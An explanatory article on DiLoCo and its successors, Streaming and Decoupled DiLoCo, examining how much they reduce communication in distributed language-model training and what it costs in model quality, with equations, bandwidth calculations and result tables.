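# DiLoCo and its successors: how far they cut communication in distributed language model training, and at what cost

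## How DiLoCo trains one model with rare synchronization

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) trains one language model on several groups of chips that have only slow links between them. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for dozens or hundreds of steps. The groups then pool their changes, and every copy continues from the pooled result. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *DiLoCo* (2023). Two successors, Streaming DiLoCo (2025) and Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), keep the idea but change how and when the copies exchange data.

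Developers usually train large models on thousands of chips in one place, joined by very fast cables. If distant data centers could share a training run over slower links, no single site would have to house all the hardware. Whether that works depends on how much communication the method removes and how it affects the quality of the finished model. Researchers have reported 100-, 400- and 500-fold savings, but these figures come from different settings and don't all measure the same quantity.

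### Why data-parallel training needs fast links

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Most language models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and of their squares, and uses these averages to scale the update.

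In data-parallel training, the standard method, every copy of the model processes different data and all copies average their gradients at every step. Each copy applies the same averaged gradient, so the copies stay identical, and the outcome matches that of one machine working through the whole batch. But a gradient contains one number per parameter, so the message is as large as the model and goes out at every step. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give a lower bound on the time for one such averaging. For $R$ machines, a gradient of $V$ bits, links of $W$ bits per second and a delay of $\varepsilon$ seconds, it is

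$$\frac{2V}{W}\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)+\varepsilon .$$

The chips can't start the next step until they have the averaged gradient, so they sit idle when the link is slow. One remedy is to use a larger batch, so that the chips do more computing per exchange, but very large batches tend to give worse models. The other is to exchange less often.

### The two loops

DiLoCo takes the second course. Call each separately trained copy a replica (authors also write worker, island or learner), and let there be $M$ of them. Let $H$ be the synchronization interval, the number of ordinary training steps between two exchanges. A round $t$ starts from the shared parameters $\theta^{(t-1)}$, and each replica $m$ copies them:

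$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta^{(t-1)} .$$

Each replica then takes $H$ inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. A replica may itself consist of many chips in one data center, which go on averaging their gradients at every step over the fast local network. After $H$ steps each replica subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with, and the replicas average the differences:

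$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}-\theta_m^{(t)}\right).$$

This average is the outer gradient. It has the size of an ordinary gradient but summarizes $H$ steps of movement on every replica. The outer optimizer then treats it as if it were a gradient. DiLoCo uses SGD with Nesterov momentum, which Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, write out with a momentum buffer $b$, a decaying sum of past outer gradients:

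$$b^{(t)}=\mu\, b^{(t-1)}+\Delta^{(t)},\qquad \theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\eta\left[\mu\, b^{(t)}+\Delta^{(t)}\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the outer learning rate and $\mu$ the momentum. Every replica receives the new $\theta^{(t)}$, and the next round begins.

With the original momentum settings, $\eta=0.7$ and $\mu=0.9$, the first outer step moves the shared model by $0.7\times1.9=1.33$ times the average displacement of the replicas, somewhat further than plain averaging would. If every later round produced the same outer gradient, the step would grow toward seven times that displacement. In practice, outer gradients differ between rounds, so the momentum buffer mostly accumulates the movement that successive rounds share.

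Each replica keeps its own AdamW averages from round to round. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that synchronizing them too tripled the data to transmit without significantly improving the model. Data-parallel training with AdamW holds three numbers per parameter in memory (the parameter and two running averages). DiLoCo's outer loop raises this to five by adding the last shared value and the momentum buffer.

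Defazio and colleagues describe the reasons for DiLoCo's effectiveness as poorly understood. Charles and colleagues point out that the outer gradient is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

### What DiLoCo inherits

Almost every part of the method is older than DiLoCo. In local SGD, workers run plain SGD separately and occasionally average their parameters. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that, for smooth, strongly convex problems, the interval between averages can grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps without slowing convergence. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem is encouraging but does not guarantee the same result for neural networks.

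Federated averaging, or FedAvg, applied the same scheme to phones that hold private data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) reported in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronized SGD. They also ran a small test that helps explain why the replicas must restart from shared parameters. Averaging two digit-recognition networks that started from different random parameters produced a network that performed poorly. When the two started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original.

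Reddi, Charles and colleagues then observed in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) that averaging parameters is equivalent to an SGD step with learning rate 1 on the averaged difference. Any other optimizer can replace SGD in this step, and they called the resulting family of methods FedOpt. DiLoCo belongs to this family. It uses AdamW as the inner optimizer and Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer, takes a large number of inner steps $H$, and keeps the inner optimizer states between rounds.

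DiLoCo includes several older methods as special cases. With SGD in both loops and an outer learning rate of 1, it is FedAvg, which is the same as local SGD when all replicas draw on the same kind of data. If $H=1$ as well, it becomes data-parallel SGD. A single round with plain averaging at the end gives one-shot averaging, also known as a model soup. Douillard, Feng and colleagues credit an earlier federated method that also used an outer Nesterov step, on a one-layer network with two replicas that communicated every 20 steps.

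### Four measures of communication

An example, calculated rather than measured, helps distinguish the claims about savings. Two replicas of a model with 10 billion parameters exchange 16-bit numbers, which *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), an open-source replication, found precise enough for outer gradients without loss of quality. Each exchange sends 160 gigabits, or 20 gigabytes, in each direction. One training step takes 0.8 seconds of computing, the value that *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) assumes for a model of this size.

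Data-parallel training moves 160 gigabits every 0.8 seconds, which requires 200 Gbit/s even if communication fully overlaps with computation. With $H=500$, DiLoCo moves the same 160 gigabits once per 400 seconds of computation, an average of 0.4 Gbit/s. However, the replicas can only start sending this data after every 500th step, and in plain DiLoCo they wait for the result before continuing. At 1 Gbit/s, the exchange takes 160 seconds, so training pauses for that long after every 400 seconds of computation.

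| Measure | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, $H=500$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total communication over 50,000 steps, each way | 1,000 terabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Average bandwidth per second of computing | 200 Gbit/s | 0.4 Gbit/s |
| Peak bandwidth, if an exchange must finish in 0.8 s | 200 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s |

Total communication and average bandwidth fall by a factor of $H$. Peak bandwidth, the link speed needed during a synchronization, does not fall, because each exchange still carries the whole model. Streaming DiLoCo aims to spread out that burst by sending the model in fragments while training continues.

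For someone who has to rent the link, the useful figure is a fourth one: the speed needed for a given compute utilization, the share of time that chips spend computing instead of waiting. If $s$ is the computing time per step, and the replicas pause for each exchange, utilization is

$$U=\frac{Hs}{Hs+V/W}.$$

In the example, a 1 Gbit/s link keeps the chips computing 71% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 7.6 Gbit/s. A link that matches the average rate of 0.4 Gbit/s leaves the chips idle half the time.

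DiLoCo's advantage over data-parallel training in required bandwidth is smaller than a factor of $H$, and it shrinks as the target utilization rises. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues simulated a 10-billion-parameter model at $H=100$. To reach 50% utilization, data-parallel training needed 104.8 Gbit/s and plain DiLoCo needed 1.7 Gbit/s, a ratio of about 60. To reach 95%, they needed 268.3 and 33.9 Gbit/s, a ratio of about 8, although total communication differed by a factor of 100 in both cases. The simulated data-parallel run can exchange the gradients of some layers while it computes others, whereas plain DiLoCo has to stop computing while it synchronizes.

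### The 2023 experiment

Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. For the main test, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then for another 64,000 steps (128 rounds) with 8 replicas and $H=500$. They scored the models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

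| Method | Exchanges between replicas | Sequential steps | Data and compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary batch | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, eightfold batch | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| One model, eight times as many updates | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |
| DiLoCo | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |

The "500 times less" communication figure compares DiLoCo's 128 exchanges with the 64,000 of a data-parallel run on an eightfold batch. It measures total communication and does not describe peak bandwidth. DiLoCo also reached better perplexity than that run, but this result deserves some caution because the larger batch might have benefited from its own learning rate. The team searched over outer optimizer settings but lists only one inner learning rate.

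The run with eight times as many updates used the same amount of text and compute as DiLoCo and ended at a perplexity of 14.72. DiLoCo therefore learned less from each token than one model taking its steps in sequence, but its run was eight times shorter. The explanation given in the DiLoCo paper is that the outer updates have, in effect, too large a batch. Data-parallel training was equally fast but lost even more data efficiency, which suggests that the loss at this scale came more from working in parallel than from synchronizing rarely.

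In its other tests, the team explored the method's limits, mostly with the 150-million-parameter model. They varied $H$ from 50 to 2,000. More frequent exchange gave better models, but the gains were small below $H=500$. Raising $H$ from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. A possible reason is that the outer gradients grew more alike across replicas as $H$ increased from 250 to 1,000. The team suspects that longer stretches of training average out the noise of single steps and leave a common direction.

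Training each replica on a different kind of text had little effect on final perplexity. The team sorted C4 into clusters of similar text and gave each replica one cluster, weighting the outer gradients by cluster size. With 8 replicas and $H=500$, perplexity was 15.02, against 15.08 when each replica drew a random sample, though the random split learned faster early on. Lost messages also had little effect. In a simulation of network failures, each replica's outer gradient was dropped with some probability, and a replica whose gradient was dropped continued from its own parameters. When half of the gradients were dropped and the replicas trained on different clusters, perplexity spiked temporarily and ended 2.1% higher. Discarding half of the values in each outer gradient raised perplexity by 0.39%.

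Adding replicas helped less and less. When the replicas trained on dissimilar data with $H=500$, perplexity was 15.18 for 4 replicas, 15.02 for 8, 14.91 for 16 and 14.96 for 64. Each replica took the same number of steps, so going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times the data and compute but lowered perplexity by only 0.06. Later studies hold the total amount of data fixed as replicas increase, so their results are not directly comparable with these.

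DiLoCo with 8 replicas improved on a single ordinary model by 4.33% at 60 million parameters, 7.45% at 150 million and 7.49% at 400 million, but the same caveat applies because it had eight times the data. The DiLoCo paper speculates that larger models would suffer less interference when averaged, but leaves this for others to test.

Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, instead of after the 24,000 steps of ordinary training, raised perplexity by only about 0.1. When the number of replicas changed during a run, quality depended on the total compute and hardly on when it was used. For example, 4 replicas followed by 8 did about as well as 8 followed by 4.

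### Choosing the outer optimizer

The inner settings were conventional. Each replica used AdamW with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, 1,000 warm-up steps, weight decay of 0.1, and batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For the outer step, the team tuned and compared plain SGD, SGD with ordinary momentum, Adam, and Nesterov momentum. Plain SGD and Adam did poorly, and Adam was unstable until they raised its $\epsilon$, a constant that limits the size of its steps, to 0.1. Nesterov momentum worked best, with an outer learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, and all the main experiments used these values. Lowering the outer learning rate during training made no difference. The inner learning rate already falls, which shrinks the outer gradients.

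Later papers also found that Nesterov momentum works better than plain SGD. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.950 with Nesterov momentum and 2.990 with SGD for a 178-million-parameter model trained with 8 replicas and $H=30$. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports the same ranking for a decentralized method related to DiLoCo, with up to 32 replicas.

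## How Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo spread out and shrink the traffic

Plain DiLoCo synchronizes rarely, but each synchronization sends the whole model, and training pauses until it finishes. In Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard, Donchev and colleagues published in 2025, the replicas send the model in fragments, keep training while a fragment travels, and send each number in 4 bits. To measure the effect of each change, the team trained 500-million-parameter models on 11 billion tokens (pieces of words) from the C4 dataset.

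### Sending the model in fragments

A language model is largely a stack of similar layers. Streaming DiLoCo splits the stack into fragments of three layers and synchronizes the fragments at different times. Each fragment still takes $H$ inner steps between synchronizations. With $H=100$ and two fragments, for example, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350.

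Total communication stays the same, but peak bandwidth falls with the size of the fragment. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so each exchange carries an eighth of the data. The team's simulated 10-billion-parameter model has 48 layers and so 16 fragments, which would split the 160-gigabit message from the earlier example into 16 messages of about 10 gigabits each.

Smaller fragments would lower the peak further, but the team chose three layers per fragment as a compromise between bandwidth and loss. They also spread each fragment's layers through the depth of the model instead of grouping adjacent layers, which slightly lowered the loss and made the exchanges easier to overlap with computation.

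All layers keep training between synchronizations. FedPart, a federated method from about the same time, instead freezes the layers that are not due for exchange. This leaves 15 layers of an 18-layer model frozen at any moment, and in a test it raised evaluation loss from 2.67 to 3.21.

Because the schedules are staggered, the shared model combines fragments from different steps. It still works well. In the team's comparison, it had a loss of 2.67, against 2.68 for an average of the replicas' current parameters and 2.77 for a single replica.

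### Training while a fragment travels

After sending a fragment, the replicas train for another $\tau$ inner steps before they use the result. Each replica then applies the outer optimizer to the last shared version of the fragment, which gives a new shared version $\tilde\theta_p$, and mixes it with its own current parameters:

$$\theta_{m,p}\leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{m,p}+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_p .$$

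With $\alpha=0$, the replica discards the updates it made to that fragment during the $\tau$ steps. With $\alpha=1$, it uses nothing from the other replicas, and with $\alpha=0.5$, it averages its own version of the fragment with the synchronized one.

Loss rose by less than 0.2% for overlaps of up to 10 steps. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, overlaps beyond 5 steps saved little extra time, so the team recommends a maximum of 5, though its main experiments used 1 step. The delay can also differ between replicas, which would help if they ran on chips of different speeds. The loss hardly changed when one of two replicas waited 1 step and the other up to 5.

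In the 10-billion-parameter example, a step takes 0.8 seconds, so an overlap of 5 steps gives each 10-gigabit message 4 seconds to arrive. A 2.5 Gbit/s link is then enough to avoid any waiting.

The overlap may need the fragments to be stable. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) reimplemented a 5-step overlap without fragments for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 8 replicas. Training diverged after about 900 steps at $H=100$, and after about 500 steps with Streaming DiLoCo's own outer learning rate of 0.4 and $H=30$. They conclude that fragments are crucial, which is plausible because with fragments a late update disturbs only a few layers at a time. However, their runs also had four times as many replicas as the original ablations.

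In their simulation, exchanging the whole model over a 100 Mbit/s link took as long as about 180 training steps, so overlapping the exchange with 5 steps of training still left utilization at only 36%.

A longer overlap would help on such links. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) extends the overlap to a full synchronization interval, so replicas apply the previous round's outer gradient. In the "eager" version, each replica takes the previous round's average and replaces its own old contribution with its new one. According to *LACCO* (2026), the simple delayed update can slow convergence, while the eager correction lets replicas drift apart because each applies a slightly different outer update.

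### Sending 4 bits per number

The replicas compute their gradients in 32 bits but compress outer gradients to 4 bits before sending them. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so each number becomes a positive or negative power of two. The receiving side adds the outer gradients in 32 bits to keep the sum accurate.

Lowering the precision from 32 bits to 4 did not affect the loss in the 500-million-parameter tests. Setting some of the values to zero was significantly worse, especially when they were chosen at random. More elaborate ways of zeroing values can be combined with fragments, as *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) does in a 1-billion-parameter model with 8 replicas and $H=15$. Keeping about 3% of the values shrinks a full exchange to 35 megabytes, and splitting it into three fragments reduces each message to about 12 megabytes.

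Streaming DiLoCo stores as many numbers per parameter as plain DiLoCo, two thirds more than data-parallel training. But it uses the extra numbers for only one fragment of the model at a time, on a schedule known in advance, so the rest can be kept in the host computer's cheaper CPU memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the paper calculates that this adds about 20 gigabytes to the 1,117 already needed on the training chips, or 2%.

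### The 1-billion-parameter test

The team tested the full method by training a 1-billion-parameter model on Dolma, another large text collection, with $H=100$. The main comparison used 2 replicas, and an appendix adds runs with 4. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tests of common sense, physical reasoning and school science, respectively.

| Tokens | Method | Data exchanged (terabytes) | Evaluation loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
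|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | Data-parallel | 441 | 2.67 | 42.1 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| 25 billion | Streaming, $M=2$ | 1.10 | 2.66 | 42.1 | 67.5 | 38.4 |
| 25 billion | Streaming, $M=4$ | 0.55 | 2.73 | 38.9 | 66.9 | 39.6 |
| 250 billion | Data-parallel | 4,418 | 2.45 | 53.9 | 70.5 | 44.2 |
| 250 billion | Streaming, $M=2$ | 11.05 | 2.45 | 54.2 | 71.4 | 41.9 |
| 250 billion | Streaming, $M=4$ | 5.52 | 2.47 | 52.2 | 70.3 | 42.5 |

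With 2 replicas, Streaming DiLoCo matched data-parallel training on loss at both budgets. After 250 billion tokens, it did slightly better on two of the tests and 2.3 points worse on ARC-Easy.

The paper's "400 times fewer bits" is the ratio of 441 to 1.10. A factor of 100 comes from synchronizing every 100 steps and a factor of 4 from the lower precision, which implies that the data-parallel baseline sent 16-bit numbers. Fragments and overlap don't affect this ratio because they only change when the data is sent.

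The absolute volumes are harder to reconcile with the team's time estimates. The team estimates that the 25-billion-token data-parallel run would take 109 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, which can carry only about 49 terabytes in that time. The volumes would fit better if they were in terabits, which would leave their ratio unchanged. Over the same link, the team estimates that Streaming DiLoCo would take 0.88 hours, compared with 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth.

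The runs with 4 replicas used twice the overall batch size of those with 2 and took half as many steps, so they would finish in about half the time. Their loss was 0.07 higher at 25 billion tokens and 0.02 higher at 250 billion. Because batch size and replica count both doubled, these runs can't show which of the two raised the loss.

In a comparison on C4 with 1 billion parameters, 2 replicas and $H=30$, plain DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.49 and Streaming DiLoCo reached 2.48, so the three changes together did no visible harm.

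### The simulated bandwidth requirement

The team estimated the link speed the method needs by simulating the training schedule. The simulator treats each layer's forward pass, backward pass and data exchange as separate tasks, some of which must wait for others, and calculates compute utilization from how long the tasks take. The table gives the simulated link speed, in Gbit/s, that each method needs to reach 95% utilization with $H=100$.

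| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| Plain DiLoCo | 23.3 | 33.9 | 49.4 |
| With fragments | 16.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4 bits | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The paper also summarizes this result more loosely, as 1 to 5 Gbit/s against 100 to 300 Gbit/s for data-parallel training. For the 10-billion-parameter model, synchronizing in fragments reduces the bandwidth that plain DiLoCo needs by a factor of about 2.5, overlapping communication with computation reduces it by another factor of 2, and sending values at lower precision reduces it by a further factor of more than 4.

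With the full method, larger models need less bandwidth because the assumed computing time per step grows from 0.1 seconds at 1 billion parameters to 4.9 seconds at 100 billion, which leaves more time for each exchange. The result depends on those step times, and the paper gives two values, 40% and 60%, for the chip efficiency they are based on. The simulator also leaves out the local networks inside each data center.

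### Letting replicas run independently

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the replicas in step, so if one slows down or fails, the others eventually have to wait for it. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026), replicas never wait for one another. Each one trains on its own data and exchanges fragments with a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and holds the shared parameters and outer momentum.

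After every step, each replica reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until at least $K$ of the $M$ replicas have reported. This minimum quorum is usually 1. It then uses any spare time to let more replicas join. The spare time is

$$\tau\, t_{\text{step}}-\left(t_{\text{quorum}}+t_{\text{sync}}\right),$$

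where $t_{\text{step}}$ is the length of a training step, $t_{\text{quorum}}$ the time needed to reach the quorum and $t_{\text{sync}}$ the time needed to exchange the fragment. The extra wait, or grace window, takes up only part of this slack, so it doesn't delay training.

The synchronizer then collects the fragment from the replicas that reported and computes a weighted average of their changes. A replica's weight is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A replica that processed twice as many tokens as another gets four times the weight if both took the same number of steps, and twice the weight if it took twice as many steps.

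Finally, the synchronizer applies the Nesterov outer step and sends the new fragment to all replicas, which overwrite their copies. Mixing in local values with $\alpha=0.5$ helped with 2 replicas and long overlaps, but $\alpha=0$ (no mixing) worked best with more replicas.

All the main experiments used 24 fragments, $H=24$ and $\tau=2$, so the replicas send and receive one fragment at every step. To even out the traffic, the team packed the model's individual parameter arrays into fragments of similar size instead of following layer boundaries. This made no clear difference to test scores in a 2-billion-parameter model.

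### Merging many replicas

Plain averaging shrinks the outer step as replicas are added. Outside the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, the team found that the replicas' outer gradients are almost at right angles. The average of $M$ such vectors of length $R$ is only about $R/\sqrt{M}$ long. With 8 replicas, that is about 35% of $R$, so the outer optimizer would need new settings whenever $M$ changes.

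The team's remedy, radial-directional averaging, averages lengths and directions separately. For outer gradients $v_1,\dots,v_M$ with equal weights it computes

$$\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert v_i\rVert\right)\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},\qquad u=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The merged update has the average direction and average length of the replicas' updates, however many replicas there are. The embedding layer still uses plain averaging. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens with 16 replicas, switching from plain averaging to this method elsewhere raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. With 8 replicas, text scores rose by only 0.3 points and image scores by 3.4.

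### Bandwidth across eight data centers

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, reports that it needs 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data-parallel training. Both figures are simulated for a 5-billion-parameter model across 8 data centers, with 1-second steps, 4-bit numbers and 95% utilization. With 5-second steps, they fall to 0.17 and 40 Gbit/s. With 1-second steps and 16-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

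With $H=24$ and a quarter of the bits, the replicas exchange about 96 times less data in total than a data-parallel run that sends 16-bit gradients. The ratio of about 236 is larger than this reduction because Decoupled DiLoCo can also overlap an exchange with two full steps of computation.

Four bits seem close to the limit for this kind of rounding. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model under simulated hardware failures and found that 4-bit outer gradients raised validation loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones. Two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%.

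### Simulated hardware failures

Decoupling is mainly meant to keep a failure in one replica from stopping the others. The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds on average. The table shows the simulated goodput, the share of allocated cluster time that goes into useful training steps. Elastic data-parallel training can drop the failed part of the cluster and continue with the rest, but it has to pause to reorganize.

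| Simulated chips | Data-parallel, not elastic | Data-parallel, elastic | Decoupled DiLoCo, $M=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The announcement compares the 88% with the 27% for training without elasticity. The 58% for elastic training is a more informative baseline, since elastic training already exists. Eight replicas of 150,000 chips each, 1.2 million in total, have the same goodput as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips. The method in effect splits one huge cluster into eight smaller ones that fail separately. The team chose the failure rate and cluster sizes arbitrarily, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the goodput of a particular cluster.

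The team tested how failures affect the trained model by replaying simulated failure records during real training on a few thousand chips. They trained a 5-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a Google model family, on 1 trillion tokens of text and images. Data-parallel training without failures averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests. Decoupled DiLoCo, with 8 replicas and failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 and 58.6. The announcement gives one overall score for each method, 64.4% for data-parallel training and 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo.

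After the same fine-tuning, the models differed more. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the data-parallel model scored 21.4 and the Decoupled DiLoCo model from the failure run scored 18.3. The Decoupled DiLoCo model did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 28.7 against the data-parallel model's 23.8.

Replicas can also join during a run. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, training started with 4 replicas, and 12 more joined for half of the total computation. Training time fell to 62% of the original, compared with 80% when data-parallel training received the same extra chips. Test scores stayed about the same.

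### Mixed hardware and late updates

Waiting for too few replicas can do serious damage. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with 8 replicas across two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest replica ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added random speed differences of 10%.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
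| 8 | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the synchronizer usually merged a fragment from only one replica. All replicas then overwrote their copies with the result, so the others lost their recent work on that fragment. Adding a grace window restored the scores and kept the chips fully busy.

A different risk is that outer gradients arriving many rounds late can make the Nesterov outer optimizer unstable, as Shah and Sun (2026) found in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*. In a 1-billion-parameter model with 2 replicas and $H=8$, a delay of 8 rounds drove the loss to 241, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. Their alternative, which shrinks old updates before applying them, reached 9.9.

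These runs lasted only 150 rounds, and even the better result is barely below the level of guessing. The delays were also much longer than Decoupled DiLoCo should produce. When a replica returns after a long failure, it copies the current state from a healthy replica, and Decoupled DiLoCo limits this recovery to $H$ steps, or one round for each fragment.

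## How model size, replica count and optimizer settings affect quality

The 2023 experiments gave DiLoCo more data with each added replica, so they don't measure how much dividing a fixed amount of training among replicas reduces quality. Charles and colleagues measured this by training the same model on the same number of tokens with data parallelism and with DiLoCo, splitting each DiLoCo batch among the replicas.

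The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on C4 with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. The DiLoCo runs used 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas and $H=30$. The researchers searched over the inner learning rate, the batch size and five outer learning rates from 0.2 to 1 for every combination of model size and replica count. They then extrapolated the best settings to models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, where a full search would have taken too much compute.

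The table shows the data-parallel loss and DiLoCo's percentage difference from it. The percentages are recalculated from the losses because one printed figure doesn't match them. For 4 billion parameters and $M=4$, the paper gives +0.18%, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 differ by 0.27%.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=4$ | $M=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.09% | +0.66% | +1.98% | +3.90% |
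| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.16% | +0.47% | +1.45% | +3.09% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.24% | +0.24% | +1.05% | +2.34% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.25% | +0.14% | +0.86% | +2.05% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.30% | +0.15% | +0.75% | +1.70% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.37% | +0.16% | +0.49% | +1.34% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.39% | −0.13% | +0.26% | +1.07% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.27% | not run |
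| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not run |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow. With 8 replicas, DiLoCo's gap to data-parallel training shrinks from 3.9% to 1.1% across their sweep of model sizes. With 2 replicas, DiLoCo does slightly better than data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters up.

The sweep supports that conclusion, but the two largest sizes don't continue the trend. From 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, the gap with 4 replicas stays between 0.26% and 0.29%, and the advantage of a single replica halves. Imperfect settings may be the cause, since the team predicted them instead of searching for them.

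Other groups have repeated parts of the sweep. Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model on different data, also with $H=30$, and found gaps of 1.0% with 4 replicas and 2.4% with 8, almost the same as in the table. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran their own searches on models from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, with up to 16 replicas and $H=30$. In their runs, DiLoCo's gap shrank steadily with model size only at 16 replicas. They are unsure why, and list differences in tuning, data and loss calculation as possible causes.

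### Why one replica beats data-parallel training

DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication. All the chips still average their gradients at every step, and the outer step adds a little more traffic. Yet in the sweep it had a lower loss than data-parallel training at every model size.

Single-replica DiLoCo differs from ordinary data-parallel training only in its outer step. This makes it a variant of Lookahead, an older optimizer that uses plain SGD for that step.

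*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) offers an explanation based on linear regression, with plain SGD in both loops. In ordinary SGD, a higher learning rate speeds up progress but also adds noise, because each batch is a random sample of the data. Lookahead has an inner and an outer learning rate, and their product largely determines its speed when steps are small. Agarwala proves that, under mild conditions, Lookahead with a lower inner rate and an outer rate above 1 can converge faster than SGD at its best learning rate. Language models aren't linear and DiLoCo uses AdamW and momentum, so the proof shows only that such a gain is possible in principle.

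Single-replica DiLoCo is a fairer baseline than ordinary AdamW for judging the effect of splitting a run across replicas. A comparison with AdamW mixes the benefit of the outer step with the harm from splitting, and a team with fast links could get the benefit without the harm. At 2.4 billion parameters, 2 replicas are 0.26% worse than one, 4 are 0.65% worse and 8 are 1.5% worse. At 10 billion, 2 replicas tie with one, and 4 are 0.48% worse. The gain of 2-replica DiLoCo over data-parallel training is therefore no evidence that infrequent synchronization itself improves a model.

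The single-replica gain is also sensitive to tuning. For the two largest models, Charles and colleagues predicted the settings in two ways, from a separate trend for each replica count and from one joint trend, which the table above uses. At 10 billion parameters, one replica reached a loss of 2.086 with the joint settings, 0.004 lower than data-parallel training. With the separate settings, its loss was 2.103, which is 0.6% worse than data-parallel training. The choice of settings changed the loss by 0.017, about four times the reported gain. Data-parallel training had only one set of predicted settings, so DiLoCo in effect had two attempts to beat it. With 2 replicas, though, DiLoCo beat data-parallel training with either set of settings.

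At 15 billion parameters, Thérien and colleagues found that single-replica DiLoCo had a slightly higher loss than data-parallel AdamW (1.891 against 1.887) but scored 0.8 points higher on average across seven tests. They also used predicted settings at this size.

### Where the loss curves should cross

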